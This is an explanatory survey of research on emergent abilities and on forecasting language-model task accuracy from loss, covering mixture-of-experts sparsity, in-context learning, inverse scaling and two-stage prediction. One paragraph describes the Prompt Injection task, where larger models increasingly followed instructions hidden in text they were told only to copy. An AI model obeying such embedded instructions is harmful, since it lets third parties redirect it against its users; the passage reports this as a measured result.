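In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied models that contain many parallel sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens, and varied how many were active for each token. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores followed the loss, as Du and colleagues had found. On GSM8K, models with the same loss scored differently, and those with more active experts did better. Adding experts without activating more of them kept lowering the pretraining loss, but past a certain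 point GSM8K scores fell.

The pattern persisted after additional training with reinforcement learning, and also when each model answered 128 times and the most common answer was used. It also appeared in programming tasks. Nakamura and colleagues think reasoning needs more active computation per token, and more training text per parameter, than recall does.

A single loss value can't mark the point at which mixture-of-experts models begin to solve maths problems. This is a serious limit on the loss-based definition, because GSM8K is one of the four tasks with a reported threshold, and developers now commonly use mixture-of-experts designs for their leading models. Du and colleagues had listed such designs among the things they hadn't tested.

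Ordinary Transformers can also depart from the rule. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. Fine-tuning weakens the relation further. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model with a pretraining loss of 2.71 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than a version with a loss of 2.61. The two differed only in the strength of weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training. This result doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who restrict their claim to models that get the task in a prompt, without fine-tuning.

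### Finding a threshold before crossing it

Plotting performance against loss makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't reveal a threshold in advance. A developer in the Zhipu team's position whose best model has a loss of 2.3 could use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach 2.1. But the MMLU scores of all the models so far would be flat at 25%, with no sign that they start to rise at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues write that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating the performance of models with higher loss, and that there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

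Once one model has crossed the threshold for an ability, developers can use the loss to estimate which other models could cross it. If a developer found the threshold with an 8.9-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula behind the second table would predict that a 1.2-billion-parameter model could also reach it with a trillion tokens of similar text. The smaller model would take slightly more compute to train but far less to run.

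## Are emergent abilities only in-context learning and instruction following?

A loss threshold marks where an ability appears, but it doesn't identify what the model has gained. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath, argued that larger models get better at one general skill, in-context learning, and that most abilities called emergent are uses of that skill on particular tasks.

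*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives a simple example of in-context learning. The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, which had only been pretrained, the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12. The two solved sums show that the rule is to add the numbers and then add one. Tayyar Madabushi also worked on the 2024 paper.

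### Testing models without examples

Most of the tests in the catalogue of emergent abilities put solved examples in the prompt. A model that passes may have the ability, or it may be picking up a pattern from the examples. An instruction-tuned model may also pass because it has practised similar tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore tested base models, without instruction fine-tuning, and gave them no examples.

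According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mainly requires memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of how language works. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge together account for what looks like emergent reasoning.

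They also gave credit to correct answers whose wording did not match the reference exactly, as Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) explain in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers.

One BIG-Bench task describes the order of five coloured books on a shelf and asks which is leftmost. Bonial and colleagues report that base models can't solve such puzzles from the question alone but can when the prompt includes solved examples.

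### Instruction tuning as implicit in-context learning

Instruction-tuned models can solve the same puzzles without examples, which seems to contradict the argument. Lu and colleagues replied that these models may use an instruction much as base models use examples, to identify the kind of task. In support, they reported about 1,000 experiments in which the tasks base models solved with examples overlapped heavily with the tasks tuned models solved without them.

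Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained some of these to write their own worked examples before answering, and gave those examples to the original base model. If tuning mainly teaches a model what kind of task it faces, the base model should do about as well as the tuned model once it has the examples.

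Scores of the base and tuned models were significantly correlated across tasks. The scores were closest on the BIG-Bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data. On those tasks, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve with examples. Both kinds of model did badly on prompts translated into Scottish Gaelic, and both got worse when neutral labels such as "Input 1" replaced informative ones such as "Premise".

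The correlation is weak evidence of a shared limit. If tuning added 20 points to every score, the ranking of tasks would stay the same, so the rank correlation would be perfect. Models that start from identical pretrained parameters should also tend to do badly on the same tasks. The absence of any newly solved task is better evidence, but it comes from six BIG-Bench tasks and models of at most 13 billion parameters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues add that some test questions may have been in the pretraining text.

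### The safety conclusion

In its press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), the University of Bath called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It acknowledged that people could misuse them, for example to write fake news, but said that making them larger was highly unlikely to give them complex reasoning skills. Tayyar Madabushi said it would be premature to regulate AI on the basis of perceived existential threats.

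The reasoning is that the most worrying emergent skill would be one nobody had asked for or foreseen, such as planning. If a model can do only what its user demonstrates or explicitly describes, the user stays in control of what it does.

Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Her university, TU Darmstadt, also left room for change in its headline, *LLMs: Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024). But heise's *Study: Large language models are still a long way from human thinking* reports that the scientists expected the result to hold beyond the models they tested, for every model that hallucinates or needs prompt engineering, which describes nearly all language models.

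The step from the experiments to this conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Examples in a prompt keep a person involved because somebody has to write them. An instruction-tuned model doesn't need examples, so that involvement is missing even if the model's skill comes from "implicit" in-context learning.

### Does the explanation remove the puzzle?

According to Bonial and colleagues' summary of the 2024 account of scale, in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until it reaches a critical point at which it can solve a given task. That critical point is still a threshold, and Wei and colleagues never required a model to succeed without examples, so a task that only large models can learn from a prompt still fits their definition of emergence. The 2024 account attributes many unexplained jumps to the growth of a single skill, but researchers still have to explain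 how that skill grows.

Explaining emergent abilities by in-context learning would be useful if gains in in-context learning were predictable. *Linkpost*, a forum post about the 2023 preprint, concluded that emergent abilities may be less unexpected because these gains are fairly easy to foresee.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, offers some support. The researchers tested Pythia models of many sizes, at saved points during training, on tasks that isolate in-context learning. One task was to continue a sequence of random tokens from earlier in the prompt. Another was to name a country's new capital if it had swapped capitals with another country. Performance rose gradually and predictably on complex tasks. On easy pattern tasks it seemed to jump, though the saved points may have been too far apart to show a gradual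 rise.

They also measured how many dimensions of the network's internal activity carried the answer. The number rose early in training and then declined, in the same way for all the tasks, even where scores jumped. Forecasters could find this number steadier to follow than scores. But to predict the size at which a model will be able to solve, for example, the bookshelf puzzle, they would need to know how much in-context learning each task requires, as well as having a forecast of in-context learning on random tokens.

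Small models may lack some of the mechanisms behind in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues of how language models infer an abstract rule, such as "the third item repeats the first", from examples. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, some attention heads turned the items into abstract variables, others detected the pattern in those variables, and a third group converted the result back into a token. Four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust version of the first group and did poorly on the task. But GPT-2 is also older and was trained on less text, so its size may not explain the difference.

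The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that emergence occurs when simple components interact to produce abilities that belong to the whole network. He thinks arguments about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss this. On his view, in-context learning would presumably be an emergent ability too. Developers can't use this account, or the definition that Krakauer and colleagues propose, to predict when a skill will appear.

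### Prompted abilities and failures of elicitation

Another objection, which doesn't rest on experiments, is that an ability that needs a prompt is still an ability. If a model can write working malware after seeing three examples, someone who wants malware will supply three examples. Whether the skill comes from in-context learning therefore matters little for judging the risk of misuse. It matters more for judging the risk that a model will act in ways nobody asked for, which is the case the Bath researchers had in mind.

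Bonial and colleagues would answer that the person who writes the examples has already done the hard part by finding the general rule and showing it. This is persuasive for the modified sums, where the examples contain the whole rule, but less so for a logic puzzle, where the examples show the form of an answer and the model still has to work out the order of a new set of books.

The other objection is that a base model may fail without examples because it doesn't identify the task. Pretraining teaches it to continue text, and a likely continuation of an exam question is another exam question. Near-chance scores could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Lenient scoring helps if the model gives a correct answer in unusual words, but not if it gives no answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues themselves suggest that instruction tuning may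 simply improve a model's ability to interpret instructions. That is hard to reconcile with treating failure before tuning as proof that the ability is missing.

### Losing in-context learning

If many abilities depend on in-context learning, a model that loses in-context learning should lose them too. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found something close to this. They continued pretraining English-centred models on about 4.5 billion tokens of Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. Each run had two versions, one with 20% English text and one with none.

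To measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of a language, they wrote Copain, a test of 1,050 items with no written instructions. A prompt might show "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a new list, and the model has to infer that it should give the largest number. The table compares the versions with and without English. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, measured on new text in the target language, so lower is better.

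| Model and language | Perplexity, with / without English | Exam accuracy in the language, with / without | Copain before continued pretraining | Copain after, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 34.1% / 28.9% | 44.7% | 43.4% / 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 42.5% / 35.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% / 29.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 49.4% / 46.0% | 51.9% | 50.2% / 43.6% |
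| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 55.8% / 54.8% | 41.3% | 42.0% / 41.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 34.3% / 32.7% | 44.7% | 32.6% / 23.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 30.8% / 26.9% | 44.7% | 30.8% / 27.3% |

A model that repeated a random item from each list would score about 31% on Copain. The smaller Llama 2 trained only on Basque fell well below that, so it often failed to name any item from the list. In Arabic and Indonesian, the versions also trained on English ended near 31%, so English only partly preserved in-context learning there.

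In the Basque-only run of the smaller Llama 2, the Copain score dropped nearly to zero within the first few of 10,000 training steps and then recovered slowly. This model's parameters moved further from their starting values in the first ten steps than those of the mixed-language version did in the whole run. Elhady and colleagues suggest that the sudden change of language overwrote the skill. When English was included for only the first 10% of steps, the model still scored 42.9% on Copain and 35.1% on the Basque exams. They also report that averaging the parameters during training, which limits how far they move, prevents the drop without any English. Llama 3.1 lost almost nothing in either version, perhaps because it already predicted Basque well before this training.

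In these runs, lower loss also didn't always come with greater ability. Without English, the larger Llama 2 in Basque and the smaller one in Indonesian both had slightly lower perplexity but did worse on the exams. A loss measured on one language can therefore fail to reflect damage to a skill the model acquired from another. This is consistent with the earlier experiments on models with equal loss, because those models all trained from scratch on a single mixture of text.

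The Basque results fit the three-part explanation from Lu and colleagues quite well. Before continued pretraining, the smaller Llama 2 had its in-context learning intact but knew little Basque, and it scored 27.4% on the exams. With Basque but damaged in-context learning it scored 28.9%, and with both, 34.1%. (The exam prompts contained solved examples, so a model that can't use examples was bound to suffer.)

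The same run counts against the idea that better in-context learning produces the jumps. In the mixed-language version, exam accuracy suddenly rose 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Copain score stayed almost flat. In-context learning was probably necessary for that rise, but something else must have caused it, most likely better knowledge of Basque.

In-context learning can also disappear without a change of language. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues in which small Transformers trained on artificial data learned to use examples, then shifted to a strategy that relied more on associations stored in their parameters.

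### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, now solve long tasks from an instruction alone. Berti and colleagues think this progress casts doubt on the 2024 findings. They cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, higher than human experts.

The experiments tested what pretraining alone gives a model, so high scores don't refute them. Bonial and colleagues argue that testing a model on a task it was trained on provides no evidence of general reasoning, and developers do train reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming. It is reasonable to infer that the narrow claim that scaling up pretraining did not give the base models of 2023 reasoning they could use without examples still holds.

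The safety conclusion has held up less well. The University of Bath forecast that these models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills as they grew, and advised users not to rely on them for complex reasoning without explicit instruction. Developers have since obtained much of that reasoning with a kind of training that the 2024 experiments didn't include. Even if every emergent ability in the 2022 catalogue were in-context learning, that would be weak evidence about what developers can add afterwards.

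Bonial and colleagues have narrowed their claims to models that only process text, excluding agents and systems with tools because feedback and explicit computation can change what a model can do. They mention "thinking models" but report no tests of them. The training method they name for such models is meant to balance the preferences of different groups of people, and is not the reinforcement learning used to train models such as DeepSeek-R1.

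Within that scope, they still hold that language models extrapolate from their training data and do not apply knowledge to truly new situations. Part of their evidence is a test of identifying a social blunder in a story. Children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 on average and the best models scored 0.4, but those models were versions of Google's Flan-T5 tested in 2023. They also cite experiments in which models did much worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, but these predate reasoning models.

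They say a model would prove them wrong if it kept solving new problems when the prompt ruled out any help from patterns in its training data. This standard is fair but hard to apply. When a model has been trained on much of the web and then on many thousands of practice problems, outsiders can rarely show that the data contained nothing similar.

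## Why is task accuracy harder to predict than loss?

Loss is easier to forecast because a simple formula fits it over a wide range of scale. A multiple-choice score also starts from the log-likelihood of a piece of text, but testers then transform that number in several steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through those steps to find where the link with scale weakens.

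### From log-likelihood to accuracy

To score a multiple-choice question, a tester usually works out how probable the model finds each listed option as a continuation of the question. The score starts from the log-likelihood of the correct option, and taking the exponential gives its probability. This probability is measured against everything the model could write, including thousands of continuations that aren't on the list. The tester therefore rescales it so that the listed options add up to 1:

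share of correct option = p(correct) / (sum of p over all listed options)

Accuracy then depends only on which option has the largest share.

The table shows these steps for an invented question about which gas plants take in to make sugar. The correct option is carbon dioxide.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of carbon dioxide | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
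| Probability of oxygen | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Probability of nitrogen | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability of hydrogen | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.91 | −2.81 | −1.61 |
| Share of the correct option | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

The correct option becomes at least three times as probable at each step, yet the medium model gets the question wrong. It has learned that plants have something to do with oxygen, so the probability of the wrong option "oxygen" has grown even faster. Someone with only the two smaller models could add another 1.10 to the log-likelihood and predict −1.71 for the large one, close to the true −1.61. They still couldn't tell whether the large model answers correctly, because that also depends on the probabilities of the other three options.

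### What happened to real questions

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of public models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. Only about 40% did when the score was the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. Scoring by accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

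Part of the last drop comes from scoring answers as 0 or 1. If a family has eight models and only the largest gets a question right, the correlation is 0.58, even though the results never reverse as the models get larger. The scoring doesn't explain the larger drop from 90% to 40%, which happens before answers are marked right or wrong.

The high correlation for log-likelihood is also weaker evidence about ability than it seems. In the invented example, all four gases became more probable between the small and medium models, because a better model of English gives more probability to the name of a gas at that point in the sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues found, as Wei and colleagues had with LaMDA, that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rose together. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones could vary by several orders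 of magnitude.

The study has limits as a guide to forecasting. For OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, the researchers mostly compared copies of a single model saved during training, so compute varied but size did not. They also had scores for all the models they analysed, and didn't test whether small models' scores could predict a larger model's.

### Why the Brier score doesn't help

The 2024 study found that the Brier score doesn't make performance predictable, although the 2023 paper on metrics by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used it to make jumps disappear. The Brier score's correlations with compute were about the same as those for the shares, and usually slightly lower.

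The Brier score is continuous, but it still depends on the shares of all the listed options, including the wrong ones. In the table it rises from 0.36 to 0.76 and then falls to 0.34, while the log-likelihood rises steadily. Using a continuous metric doesn't let a forecaster predict how the wrong options will behave.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose the correct option has a share of 0.40 and the three wrong ones have 0.20 each, so the model answers correctly. If the wrong options shift to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the model answers incorrectly, although their average share is still 0.20. A forecaster who knows only the average probabilities therefore can't work out the accuracy, and would need a forecast for every option on every question.

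That is a good reason not to predict accuracy from average probabilities, but if questions flip between right and wrong independently, most of the gains and losses on a large test will cancel. The problem is bigger when many questions have the same kind of tempting wrong option, because they may then flip together.

### How often whole tasks scale irregularly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models at different scales on several collections of text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to the curve

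y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on a chosen validation text (text kept out of training), and a, b and c are fitted constants. Plotted against exp(c·x), such scores form a straight line, which is easy to extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. The other 28 fell into five types.

| Type | What the score does as loss falls | Why extending the curve fails |
|---|---|---|
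| Inverse | Gets worse | The decline may reverse in larger models |
| Nonmonotonic | Rises over one range and falls over another | The trend in small models may point the wrong way |
| Noisy | Improves, with a lot of scatter | Many different curves fit the points |
| Trendless | Shows no clear direction | There is no trend to extend |
| Breakthrough | Follows an S-shaped curve | The early part suggests that nothing will happen |

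The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and sorting curves by shape involves judgement, so it isn't an estimate for tasks in general. But the tasks included widely used benchmarks, so irregular scaling is hard to dismiss.

The relationship between loss and accuracy on the same task can also differ between studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had tested ten of the same tasks on other models. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in Gadre's study but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a visible trend in Gadre's study but none in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

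The choice of validation text can even change which training data looks better. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages instead, the C4 models did better.

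This is probably because a model trained mostly on web pages has a high loss on code. Measuring loss on code moves that model towards the high-loss end of the plot without changing its CoQA score, so that score looks unusually high for its loss.

### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest, with a prize pool of $250,000, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. The organisers checked entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win just by exploiting quirks of OpenAI's models. They also had people answer samples of the questions, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

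McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. A larger model may follow what it learned in training instead of its instructions, for example by finishing a famous quotation correctly when told to change the ending. It may repeat human mistakes from its training text. It may do an easier task that resembles the real one, for example by completing "A beagle is not a type of ___" as if the "not" were missing. Or it may pick up a misleading pattern from the solved examples in the prompt.

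Hindsight Neglect is a case of the last kind. In one question, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The question is whether he made the right decision, and the correct answer is no, because the game loses $46.70 on average. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. Judging each bet only by whether the player won money therefore fits all ten examples but gives the wrong answer for David.

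Small models scored at about chance, but models from several developers scored below chance once training compute reached about 10^22 FLOP. A score of 20% on a yes-or-no test, where random guessing would give about 50%, is a sign that a model has learned a wrong rule.

The contest used models of up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested four sizes of Google's PaLM on the tasks. The largest took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. The table shows accuracy on five of the tasks, along with GPT-4 results from McKenzie and colleagues.

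| Task | PaLM 1B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Modus Tollens (logic) | 100% | 0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | Near 100% |
| Memo Trap (altered quotations) | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | Below chance |
| Redefine (symbols with new meanings) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Not reported |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Near 100% |

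As PaLM got larger, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, kept getting worse on four and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier "distractor" task, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can tell the two apart. They did not test this explanation, though it fits Hindsight Neglect well. On that task, a forecaster who had results from only the two smaller PaLMs would have predicted that a larger model would do even worse, but the largest scored 88.3%.

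Some of the U-shaped curves are weak evidence that accuracy recovers with scale. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, the larger PaLMs still did worse than the small ones. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so the smallest model's perfect score probably reflects a tendency to answer "Yes".

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In the Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy sentences, and then declined as they began to follow the instructions. A forecast based on the smaller models would have missed this growing security problem.

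Reasoning models can also be scaled by having them write more text before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning caused little decline on the Prize tasks, but they built new tasks on which it lowered accuracy. In one, the model had to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer.

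Inverse scaling also occurs on ordinary benchmarks, where averages can hide it. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models that process both images and text. The largest model in each family usually scored at or near the top on whole benchmarks. But in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on narrower categories of question, a smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than a larger one.

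Some of these cases are probably due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. The strongest cases are harder to attribute to chance. On a jigsaw task with 150 questions, the 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 model scored 79% and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 59%. Models of different sizes in the same family can also differ in training data and in the part that processes images, so the extra parameters may not have caused the drop.

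### Which causes can researchers remove?

Small tests are the easiest problem to fix. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 50% and 52%. If their errors are independent, the better model will score lower about 30% of the time on a test with 300 questions, and about 0.2% of the time on one with 10,000. The Inverse Scaling Prize required at least 300 examples and recommended about 1,000.

Wrong answer keys can also be fixed once someone notices them. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out a test called SIQA because the software behind Gadre's results contained incorrect answers for it. In the PaLM experiments, an error in the first release of the Prize data made the version of Redefine with one solved example seem to show inverse scaling. The curve was flat with the corrected data.

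Noise can also come from the models. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues varied the training settings of their small models, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, the scaling law for loss wasn't visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Poor settings therefore add errors to the loss before a researcher tries to predict performance on any task. More thorough tuning is practical at this scale, since the smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor.

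Task accuracy depends partly on the answer format, which researchers choose. The two studies that disagreed about CommonsenseQA used different numbers of options, prompts and solved examples, and their software differed in whether the model picked a lettered option or completed a sentence. In the invented question about plants, removing oxygen from the options would raise the medium model's share for carbon dioxide from 0.30 to 0.60 and make its answer correct, with no change to the model. Researchers can remove this source of disagreement by using one format, but the forecast will then apply only to that format.

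Contamination, where test questions appear in the training text, can raise a score without any gain in the underlying ability, and nobody can undo it in a finished model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect it is why the INCITE models departed slightly from the other families in the 2024 study. New questions avoid the problem until they end up in training data.

Gadre and colleagues found that averaging scores across many tasks gives a more regular trend, so a developer can forecast the average more reliably than the score on a single task. But the average doesn't show which abilities will improve or get worse.

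The hardest cause to remove is that accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. A developer could report only the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is easy to predict but doesn't show which option the model would choose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, since the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, but they leave open whether those trends can be extended accurately to larger models. Even if they can, the method would cover only multiple-choice questions, because free-form questions have no fixed list of wrong answers.

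## How is task accuracy predicted from compute by way of loss?

Accuracy on a task often scales irregularly, but loss follows a simple formula, and models trained on the same text tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal. Most forecasting methods therefore use two-stage prediction: they predict a planned model's loss from its size and training data, then predict its accuracy from that loss. In Lourie and colleagues' description, the training data determines a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a model's position on it, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that position.

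### The procedure

1. Train a model ladder, a series of small models with the same data mixture and design as the planned large one. Vary the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.
2. Fit the loss. Take each finished model's loss, either on general text or on the correct answers to the task, and fit a formula such as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used.
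3. Fit the accuracy. Plot accuracy against loss for the ladder models, including copies saved during training, and fit a curve through the points.
4. Chain the two. Put the planned size and token count into the loss formula, then put the resulting loss into the accuracy curve.
5. Attach an error. A developer can leave out the largest ladder model, predict it from the others and see how far off the prediction is. Researchers with a large model to hand compare the forecast with its real score.

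The accuracy curve usually has one of two shapes. An exponential curve, accuracy = b + a·exp(−γL), climbs ever faster as the loss L falls. A sigmoid, accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L0))), starts near chance at high loss, climbs steeply around a loss of L0 and levels off near its maximum.

Accuracy can also be fitted directly to model size and data, without the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried this on eight multiple-choice tasks, and the average error rose above 30 percentage points. Error rose on only half the tasks, so a few fits probably failed completely. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not depend on model size. The two-stage method is more stable partly because it has more data. Its fit of accuracy to loss can use every saved copy of each model, which gave Bhagia and colleagues about 1,400 points,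 while a direct fit can use only the 16 finished models.

### A worked example

Bhagia and colleagues published the constants they fitted for MMLU, the 57-subject exam. They measured loss per byte on the text of the correct answer. Their two fits are

L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 0.26 + 0.74/(1 + exp(4.83(L − 0.62)))

The table shows both steps for four models. The smaller two belong to the ladder, and the larger two are the targets, which are versions of OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI.

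| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 39% |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 52% |
| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 54% |

The real models scored about 49% and 51.5%. The forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues were off by 0.6 and 0.3 points, while the table's predictions are off by two or three points because they use the published constants, which are rounded. An exponent printed as 0.23 could be anything from 0.225 to 0.235, and that range alone moves the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.02 in either direction and its accuracy by about 2 points.

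An error in the loss changes the predicted accuracy most at L0, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of a·k/4. For MMLU, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by at most 0.9 points. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, the same researchers fitted a = 0.73, k = 12.74 and L0 = 0.77, so the same error can change it by up to 2.3 points. The next table is for a HellaSwag forecast that puts the loss 3% too low.

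| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy at the true loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 1.1 points |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 57.2% | 5.3 points |
| 0.60 | 91.5% | 89.8% | 1.7 points |

Forecasts are therefore least reliable in the range where a model goes from mostly failing a task to mostly succeeding at it, which is the range that matters most to people worried about sudden abilities.

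The choice of curve can matter as much as the loss. At losses far above L0, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential. An exponential that matches the lower tail of the MMLU sigmoid predicts the same 27% accuracy for the smallest ladder model, but 42% instead of 39% for the largest and 65% instead of 52% for the 7-billion-parameter target. Refitting the exponential to the ladder would narrow that gap, but small models clustered on the lower part of the curve provide little information about where it bends.

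### Forecasts of real models

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the main versions, and it predicts average accuracy across tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They used between 5 and 640 training tokens per parameter, because developers now often train a smaller model for longer than is efficient so that it is cheaper to run. Their accuracy curve is the exponential, fitted to the loss on ordinary web text, and the p^L formula for exact match is a special case of it.

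A fit to training runs totalling 2.4×10^19 FLOP predicted, to within 0.7%, the loss of a model trained with over 300 times as much compute. Predicting accuracy took a larger fit, which used 2.7×10^20 FLOP to predict the average error rate over 17 tasks for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with about 20 times as much compute. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value for models trained on the RedPajama collection, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb.

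The 0.05% error was partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the accuracy fit, the same forecast was off by 10.64%. The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection from 46, which included only tasks on which a model with about 154 million parameters already beat chance by 10 points. Lourie and colleagues later found that most of the 46 scale irregularly.

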